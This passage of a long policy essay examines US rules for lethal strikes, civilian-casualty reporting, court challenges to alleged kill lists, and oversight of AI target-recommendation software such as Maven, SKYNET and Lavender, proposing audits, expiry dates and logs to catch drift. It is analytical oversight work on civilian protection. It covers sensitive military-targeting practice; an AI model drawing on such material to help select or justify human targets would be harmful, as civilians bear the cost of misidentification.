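The 2013 guidance required a report within 48 hours on the number of combatants killed or wounded and any collateral damage. The visible items on the form include no entry for people whom nobody could identify. Biden's rules improved on this by calling for the number and identities of the dead. Trump's rules require independent analysis after operations, but the written report to the White House is due within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign, or when officials consider renewing it. A mistaken criterion could therefore stay in use throughout a long campaign before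 a report was due.

### The rules that apply now

Trump rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his own from 2017. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), sent to Congress in February, confirms this and describes the 2017 rules as the policy for US direct action since then. The administration does not appear to have announced a replacement. The operating plans under those rules are secret, so the public cannot know how the rules vary by country.

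Hegseth loosened the constraints further in February 2025, when he signed a directive at a meeting with Africa Command's leaders in Germany. A senior defence official told CBS News that the approach lowered the threshold for strikes, widened the selection of targets, and raised the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths. Hegseth shared the report with the comment "Correct." The directive is not public, and it is unclear whether the older requirement for two independent forms of intelligence survived.

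Officials defend the change on grounds of speed and local knowledge. Brian Hughes, a National Security Council spokesman, told the Washington Examiner that Biden-era bureaucracy had prevented troops from doing their job (*Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*, 2025). Sebastian Gorka, the White House counterterrorism director, told The Free Press that the administration had ended "the insanity of the 8,000-mile UAV joystick". Gorka has a point, since a commander in the region may know more about a target than an official in Washington. But commanders also face more pressure to produce strikes, and they know no more than officials in Washington if both rely on the same file.

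These rules cover only counterterrorism, so they did not govern the choice of Iranian naval targets at Minab. The 2013 and 2022 rules also excluded areas of active hostilities, so Obama's near-certainty policy would not have covered a campaign like Haymaker in Afghanistan.

### The count that ended and the one that remains

In July 2016, Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish an annual count of strikes outside areas of active hostilities, with the numbers of combatants and non-combatants killed. The director also had to explain why official figures differed from those of outside groups. The first release, covering 2009 to 2015, reported 473 strikes and up to about 2,600 deaths. Its highest estimate of civilian deaths was 116, less than one in 20 of the dead. Outside estimates of civilian deaths ranged from 200 to 1,000.

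A second release in January 2017 reported 53 strikes in 2016, with up to 441 combatants and one non-combatant killed. The Trump administration did not publish the next count, and in March 2019 Trump revoked the requirement. Officials called it unnecessary because Congress had ordered the Pentagon to report civilian casualties. But that law covered only military operations, so the CIA's strikes dropped out of public reporting.

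The remaining report can still lead to important admissions. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes the edition covering 2025, published in August 2026. In it, the Pentagon accepted that it had killed 80 civilians at Yemen's Ras Isa port and 68 at a detention centre. It also accepted five deaths in Sanaa, more than Airwars had initially recorded. The willingness to revise a count upwards is a reason not to dismiss the whole process as a cover-up.

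All three Yemen cases, however, reached the military through Airwars. The group documented at least 30 incidents in the seven-week campaign, with at least 224 civilian deaths. The Pentagon accepted 153 deaths in three incidents. The report recognised no civilian harm from declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria in 2025 and omitted the boat strikes. A system that depends on outsiders to report deaths works best at a port, where colleagues can name the dead, and worst at sea or in a remote valley. It may not work at all if the government denies the strike. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discusses reports of renewed US drone strikes there despite official denials.

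The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, launched in 2022, created a centre for civilian protection, put specialists in military commands and set out to standardise investigations. Its plan also addressed mistaken identification and confirmation bias, so its staff might have questioned the signs used to identify a target as well as the blast radius. Hegseth ended the programme in 2025. Airwars, citing a May 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, says the administration cut funding for critical civilian-protection roles.

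The programme did not run long enough to show how many errors it could prevent. Its closure did not cause the misidentifications in Pakistan or Kabul, which happened before the programme existed. But the cuts removed people whose job included asking what civilians were doing near a target, and Bloomberg's sources named those cuts among the causes of what happened at Minab.

### Reports to Congress

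Congress learns about strikes through secret notifications and regular reports. The 2013 guidance called for prompt notice of new operational plans, expanded authority and completed operations. It also called for an update at least every three months on the named people approved for killing. These notices and updates let members follow the growth of a campaign. The published provisions did not require an agency to disclose a classifier's threshold, the labels in its training data or how often the signs it relied on had been wrong.

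In its February 2026 report, the White House had to describe any change in the criteria for treating people as lawful targets under the 2001 law authorising force against those behind the September 11 attacks. The entry reads "No change", although the same report describes new boat strikes on drug-trafficking organisations. The president ordered those strikes under his constitutional powers, so they didn't change the criteria under the 2001 law. A member of Congress who checked only the entry on criteria would have missed one of the largest expansions of lethal targeting in decades.

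Congress can demand better information, as it did when it required the annual casualty report. But members often learn of a problem after a strike and depend on the Pentagon for the details, as senators seeking the Minab investigation have found.

### Zaidan and Kareem go to court

In March 2017, two journalists asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to review their alleged inclusion on a US "kill list". In the case, *Zaidan v. Trump*, Ahmad Zaidan relied on his appearance in the leaked SKYNET slides, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who reported on rebels in Syria, relied on five explosions that had nearly killed him in the summer of 2016. Two hit his news organisation's office, and another destroyed one of its vehicles while he sat in a truck nearby. Both men brought all their claims under a law that allows people to challenge decisions by federal agencies.

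| Claim | Zaidan | Kareem, in the district court |
|---|---|---|
| The listing was arbitrary | No standing, 2018 | Political question, 2018 |
| It broke the law | No standing, 2018 | Political question, 2018 |
| It exceeded the agencies' legal authority | No standing, 2018 | Political question, 2018 |
| It denied due process | No standing, 2018 | State secrets, 2019 |
| It violated freedom of speech and the press | No standing, 2018 | State secrets, 2019 |
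| It was an unlawful seizure and threatened his life without due process | Not his claim | State secrets, 2019 |

Standing requires a plaintiff to show a real injury that the defendant probably caused. The judge let Zaidan use the leaked slides over the government's objection, but found nothing to connect a SKYNET score with a kill list. Zaidan had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. The claims against Trump himself failed because the president is not an "agency" under the law the plaintiffs used.

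Kareem wanted the chance to persuade the government that he was not a terrorist. The judge at first found his account plausible. She dismissed three of his claims as political questions, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, but let his constitutional claims proceed. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which protects evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The judge agreed in *Zaidan v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019) that the case could not continue without that evidence.

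Reprieve, whose lawyer Jennifer Gibson represented Kareem, overstated the decision when it said the court had ruled that the government could kill an American citizen without due process. The judge did not approve such a killing, but her ruling left Kareem with no court in which to contest one.

The appeals court replaced that ruling in January 2021. Henderson (2021), writing for the court in *Kareem v. Haspel*, found that Kareem had no standing for any of his claims, and so did not decide whether the case raised political questions or state secrets. Idlib and Aleppo were battlefields where Syrian and Russian forces were bombing rebel areas. Kareem could not plausibly show that the United States had launched any of the five strikes, or that any had been aimed at him. His lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain the missile in the third strike was a Hellfire, a type US drones use.

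That is a fair reading of the evidence about the explosions. But it leaves a person almost no way to contest a mistaken listing, because the government holds the evidence that he is on the list. Henderson worried that otherwise anyone with an electronic device who had been near several explosions and had some contact with militants could sue. In a war zone, many innocent people fit that description, including some whom a classifier might flag.

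Relatives have had little more success in court after a strike. Anwar al-Awlaki's father sued before the United States killed his son in 2011, and a judge ruled that he lacked standing. When he sued again after the killing, another judge was willing to consider the constitutional issues but found that the law gave him no claim for damages against the officials. No court in these cases tested the intelligence or the signs behind a listing.

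### Directive 3000.09 and software that recommends

The Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, once the weapons have been tested under realistic conditions.

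The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so the definition leaves out software that only recommends a name or building to a person. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A program that recommends 1,000 buildings might therefore not need the senior review that a missile choosing between two trucks could need.

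The boundary is not entirely clear, because the directive's definition of a *semi*-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify, prioritise or point out possible targets to an operator. If the Pentagon treated a platform such as Maven as part of the weapon, the directive's general requirements for testing and human judgement could apply, though the senior review probably would not. Tan argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions, not overhauling them. For recommendation software, an update would have to cover the process that produces the target list as well as the device that fires.

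US officials argue that new categories are unnecessary because existing law already binds the people who use these tools. A commander must distinguish civilians from fighters and take feasible precautions whether a recommendation comes from software, an informant or a map. US delegations have made this case at the United Nations and resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also defends the flexible word "appropriate" because a ship's crew facing an incoming missile has seconds to respond, while officers planning an attack on a building may have weeks.

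The argument about legal responsibility is persuasive. A commander cannot escape the duty to verify a target by blaming a program, and a rule requiring the same human involvement in every weapon would make some defences useless. But existing law requires commanders to verify targets without giving them the information they need to do it. An officer can sincerely judge a name on a screen without knowing that the software was trained on a list that included rescue workers.

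The policy may soon change again. In June 2026, Trump ordered a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI, according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026). In the same memorandum, he urged closer work with AI companies, provided they comply with the Pentagon's demands.

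## Checks that could detect drift

A commander or lawyer who approves strikes one at a time will have trouble noticing drift, because it shows only when somebody compares many cases over months. The table lists one check for each of the five places where drift occurs, and none of the checks requires new technology.

| Where drift occurs | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the target | A written definition and a dated log of every change | The list grows after a change of wording |
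| Sign used | A test in the region where the force uses the sign | Many ordinary people there show it |
| Threshold | Sign-off by someone who does not need the targets | Most of the people added are probably civilians |
| Record of outcomes | A separate "unknown" category | The unknown share is large or rising |
| Age of the data | An expiry date on every stored label | The date passes and nobody has looked again |

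### Logging definitions and thresholds

A useful log entry records the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, who approved it and how many people it added to the list. The Israeli military's reported extension of "human target" to junior members would have had its own entry, as would the inclusion of police officers.

The log won't show a change if practice loosens without anyone deciding that it should. A force can test for this by having different officers judge the same set of old files every few months. If one group rejected 20 of 50 files in January and another rejects only eight of them in June, the standard has loosened, even if the written definition is unchanged.

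Lowering a threshold should require the signature of someone whose superiors are not demanding more targets. The request should state how many people the change would add and how many of them are likely to be fighters, because an average for the whole list hides the weaker cases at the bottom.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a partial version of such record-keeping. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text would require covered systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". Those records could show why a system flagged a name, but it is less clear that they would show when officers began to use the word "operative" more loosely.

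### Testing a sign where the force will use it

To test a sign, analysts need to know what share of local civilians show it. They could take 200 local people whom they have good reason to consider civilians, such as nurses, traders and lorry drivers, and count how many show it. Suppose 30 do, or 15 percent. If the district has 20,000 civilian adults and 300 fighters, and every fighter shows the sign, then about 3,000 civilians show it too, and only 9 percent of the people it picks out are fighters.

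The 200 should include plenty of people whose work makes them look suspicious. SKYNET's analysts would have learned very little about reporters from a sample of schoolteachers.

Maven's early failures in bad weather showed that conditions affect simple detection too. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several bills before the US Congress that deal with testing. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that certain autonomous weapons have an error rate no higher than that of trained human operators before the Pentagon could waive its ban on them. Slotkin's comparison is sensible, but someone would first have to measure how often the human operators are wrong.

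Testing signs on civilians requires the force to collect more data about people it does not suspect. Just Security lists such surveillance among the harms of military AI. Using a small sample and deleting it after the test would limit this harm.

### Labels that expire

How long a label can safely last depends on how fast labels of that type go wrong:

maximum age = ln(1 − share of wrong labels the force will tolerate) ÷ ln(1 − share that go wrong in each period)

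Suppose the force will tolerate 5 percent of each type of record being out of date. If 1 percent of military buildings pass into civilian use each year, building labels reach that limit in about five years. If 2 percent of phones change hands each week, records of phone ownership reach it in two and a half weeks. These rates are invented, and the force would have to measure the real ones, but the two types of record need different expiry dates.

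Five years is also too long for a building that might now be a school, but even that limit would have required at least one new check of the Minab site between 2016, when the school already had its own entrances, and the strike in 2026. The building did come up for review several times, so an expiry date would have helped only if renewal required a recent picture and a written answer about the building's current use. That use was easy to find out, since the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils, as Brian Hudson notes in the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

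An expired label should take the site off the strike list until someone renews it. A notice alone would be as easy to bypass as the warnings before the Minab strike reportedly were. The renewal also has to reach the main database.

### A blind sample audit

The first four checks in this section watch the ingredients of a target list. A blind sample audit tests the list itself, by having reviewers judge a random selection of cases without seeing the software's scores. It would work like this:

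1. Draw names at random from the current list, before anyone attacks them.
2. Mix in people the software did not flag, including some just below the threshold.
3. Remove the scores, the labels and anything else that reveals who was on the list.
4. Have two reviewers separately judge each person against the written definition, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer.
5. Open the list and count how many of the flagged people the reviewers judged to be civilians.

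The second step matters because reviewers who know that every file came from the target list will expect to find fighters. The sample check reported for Lavender covered several hundred people, but nobody has said whether its reviewers could see the scores.

The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose that a list used to have a precision of 90 percent and the force wants to know if it has fallen to 80 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall, which statisticians call the power of the test. The test is one-sided, since nobody needs an alarm when precision improves. For those risks, the standard formula uses the values 1.645 and 0.84:

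cases needed = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

So a sample of about 70 flagged people is enough, whether the list has 5,000 names or 37,000. At 90 percent precision, reviewers should find about seven civilians among the 70. Finding 12 or more triggers the alarm. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives a 4 percent risk of a false alarm and a 77 percent chance of detecting the fall in precision. Reviewing 78 people and setting the alarm at 13 raises that chance to 81 percent.

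Smaller changes take more cases to detect, about 250 for a fall to 85 percent. Frequent audits also produce false alarms. If each audit has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a year of monthly audits has a 46 percent chance of at least one, so the first response to an alarm should be to check a larger sample.

Auditors should sample newly added names separately. Suppose a list of 10,000 names has a precision of 90 percent, and a lower threshold adds 1,000 people, of whom only 30 percent are fighters. Precision for the whole list falls to about 85 percent, and a sample of 70 would raise the alarm only about 40 percent of the time. But in a sample of just ten new names, reviewers would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least four civilians. If the new names were as accurate as the old ones, that chance would be only about 1 percent.

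### Why the truth is harder to get than the sample

All of these figures assume that the reviewers know who is a fighter. If precision has fallen to 80 percent, a typical sample of 70 contains 14 civilians. Suppose the reviewers use the same phone records as the software and mistake half of those civilians for fighters because their phones once belonged to fighters. The reviewers will report seven errors, the number they would expect if precision had not fallen.

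Reviewers therefore need evidence that the software did not use, such as captured membership rolls, interviews with prisoners, or informants who know the person. Such evidence is slow to collect and often does not exist. If reviewers judge 48 of the 70 to be fighters and six to be civilians, and cannot tell for the other 16, precision could be anywhere between 69 and 91 percent. The audit then cannot show whether the list has drifted. Reviewing more cases would not help, because the same share of them would probably be unclear. The money would be better spent resolving the 16.

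The result would still be useful, because if good reviewers with several days per case can't tell what a quarter of the people on a list do, an officer with 20 seconds for each can't either.

### A definition that was too broad from the start

An audit cannot fix a definition that was too broad from the start. If the written definition of a Hamas operative includes everyone on Hamas's payroll, reviewers could confirm all 70 cases and report a precision of 100 percent for a list full of clerks and police officers. In the boat strikes, an audit might confirm that every vessel belonged to a trafficking group without settling whether the people aboard were lawful targets.

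Before anyone counts anything, the definition needs a separate legal judgement, preferably from lawyers outside the command that will use it. Auditors can judge the same files twice, once under the force's definition and once under a narrower one such as Melzer's. The difference between the two sets of results would show how many people's lives depend on the legal disagreement, though not which side is right.

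### Testing official counts against outside records

The "unknown" category corrects the official record only if somebody then tries to identify the dead. Outside groups such as Airwars can help because they collect names, photographs and local reports for each strike, which investigators can match with the military's entries by date and place.

Airwars and the Pentagon had similar counts of civilian deaths in the two Yemen cases from 2025 where both figures are available. At Ras Isa port, Airwars had recorded at least 84 deaths and the Pentagon counted 80. In Sanaa, Airwars had recorded three or four and the Pentagon counted five. Most of the disagreement is over incidents the Pentagon has not accepted, which make up at least 27 of the 30 or more that Airwars documented in a campaign of over 1,000 strikes.

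Two lists can also give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose an outside group records 30 incidents and the military, working separately, finds 12, of which eight are on both lists:

estimated total = 30 × 12 ÷ 8 = 45

The two lists together contain 34 different incidents, so about 11 are missing. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails in Yemen, where all three incidents the Pentagon accepted had come from Airwars, so the formula would give 30 × 3 ÷ 3 = 30, as if Airwars had missed nothing. To test its own ability to find civilian deaths, a military would have to search before looking at the outside list.

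Outside records also contain errors. Recorders can miss people who die in remote places, count the same person twice under two spellings, or repeat a false local report. They are usually better at counting children than at establishing what a man did. The Sanaa strike hit the home of Sheikh Saleh al-Suhaili and, according to local sources, killed at least three of his children. Airwars could describe him only as "potentially" a member of the Houthis, the armed group the campaign targeted.

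These records also cannot show which software, if any, contributed to a strike. If the military published that information for each strike, even a year afterward, outsiders could make the comparison that was impossible in Somalia.

### Evidence from civilian systems

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital caught drift in the Epic Sepsis Model. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. A hospital can count alerts without knowing which ones are correct. An army could also count how many people its software flags each week at a fixed threshold, and investigate if the number doubles when the enemy has not grown. A steady count would not show that the criteria had stayed the same, because the software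 could be flagging different people.

In the study of hospital records, updates raised the false positive rate while the ranking score looked stable. A force should therefore track errors among civilians separately from any overall score. Checks are of little use unless the system's owner acts on the faults they find. Bias audits led Amsterdam to abandon its welfare-fraud software, although they found unequal treatment rather than drift.

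### Secrecy, speed, adaptation and command pressure

Armed forces will not publish their signs or thresholds, with good reason, because fighters would adjust their behavior. But inspectors with security clearance can read a log, check expiry dates and run an audit without making the signs or thresholds public. The public could still learn that reviewers examined 70 cases and found nine errors and 12 they could not resolve. Outside groups can keep casualty records without clearance.

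The need for speed rules out fewer of these checks than commanders might claim. Logging a change takes minutes, and staff can renew labels on fixed sites before a war. A blind audit at eight hours per case would take 560 hours, a week's work for 14 analysts, and it could run alongside operations. But a force attacking hundreds of people a day would do most of the damage before the results arrived, so it has to complete the first audit before it starts using the list. Regional tests of signs are the hardest to do in time. A force that enters a new country in a hurry will not have run them, and would do better to rely on acts its crews can see.

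When fighters change their behavior, old tests of the signs used to identify them are no longer reliable, and neither is a threshold chosen on old data. The tests, like the labels, therefore need expiry dates. A blind audit is more reliable because it can reveal a loss of precision whatever the cause, provided the reviewers don't use the same phone data that the fighters have learned to manipulate. Armed groups can also distort outside records by pressuring witnesses to describe dead fighters as civilians.

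The most serious objection is that the auditors may work for the commander whose list they are checking. Hiding the software's scores keeps them from swaying reviewers, but the commander still could. Threshold sign-off within the same command could quickly become a formality, and someone could order the "unknown" category reduced. Automatic expiry still works if the commander cannot switch it off, and a log still works if each entry is immediately copied to another agency. Blind audits would need reviewers who report outside the command, for example to an inspector general. Outside records are the least vulnerable to this pressure, which is a reason to publish strike dates and locations.

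### A pause after grave civilian harm

Under Hudson's proposal, the military would have to temporarily stop using the software for similar missions if there were credible evidence that a strike had done grave harm to civilians. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and how the strike was approved, and the government would have to explain publicly what part the software had played. The proposal is modeled on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new features until it understands the problem.

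The pause would give the military a reason to finish its investigations. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon has not published its findings, and Maven has stayed in use. If the system had been unavailable for similar missions in the meantime, commanders would also have wanted the investigation finished.

A pause is a poor detector of drift, though. If the trigger were ten civilian deaths in one strike, a force could kill two civilians in each of 100 strikes and never set it off. The trigger would also fail if officials recorded the dead as enemies, unless outside evidence were enough to start the pause. A pause could also switch off the wrong system. At Minab, the error was a false label in a database, and it would have stayed there with Maven turned off.

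Commanders would object that an enemy could exploit the rule by staging an atrocity or moving civilians towards targets. An exception for troops under attack, and a pause limited to the faulty part of the list, would partly address this objection. A failed audit might be a better trigger. According to Hudson, the Red Cross has already recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns about reliability or legality emerge, which can be done before a mass killing occurs. The House's defence bill has no automatic pause, and Just Security found that none of the Senate bills dealt with reviews after strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm.

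### The bills in Congress

The House and Senate have each put rules on military AI into their versions of the annual defence bill. The House version would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force. This would cover software like Maven, which is now largely outside the directive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the defence analyst Bryan Clark calls this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that the Pentagon will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves.

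The Senate committee's version would require reviews before development and before fielding, an updated legal review, and realistic testing. A review before fielding covers the system only as it was at the time. If officers lower the threshold a month later, they are using a system that differs from the one reviewed, so any logged change to the definition or threshold should reopen the review. The committee would assign the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association notes.

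Both versions would set up a system for reporting AI incidents. The Senate's would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Lowering a threshold would not count as any of these, because the software does what the officer tells it to do. Several stand-alone bills focus more on responsibility. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill covers "lethal targeting support" and would require a designated person who can override the system in practice, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bill that would designate a commander responsible for each use of force with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Naming a responsible person helps after a mistake, but it does not give that person an error rate. None of the bills appears to require a blind audit of a target list.

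The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50–46 on 14 July, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging Congress to include such rules on 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. No agreed text appears to have become law by early December, so none of these requirements is in force. Negotiators could still drop them from the final bill, which Congress often passes in December or January.

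### The talks at the United Nations

Governments ended a five-day conference in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, although a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is unsettled. Løvold, who favours binding rules, says the United States also worked to weaken the text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

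The negotiations require consensus, so any participating state can block a binding result, and one is unlikely unless Russia and the United States change their positions. The negotiations also concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Unless governments widen the scope, even a successful treaty could leave out software that recommends people as targets for an officer to approve.
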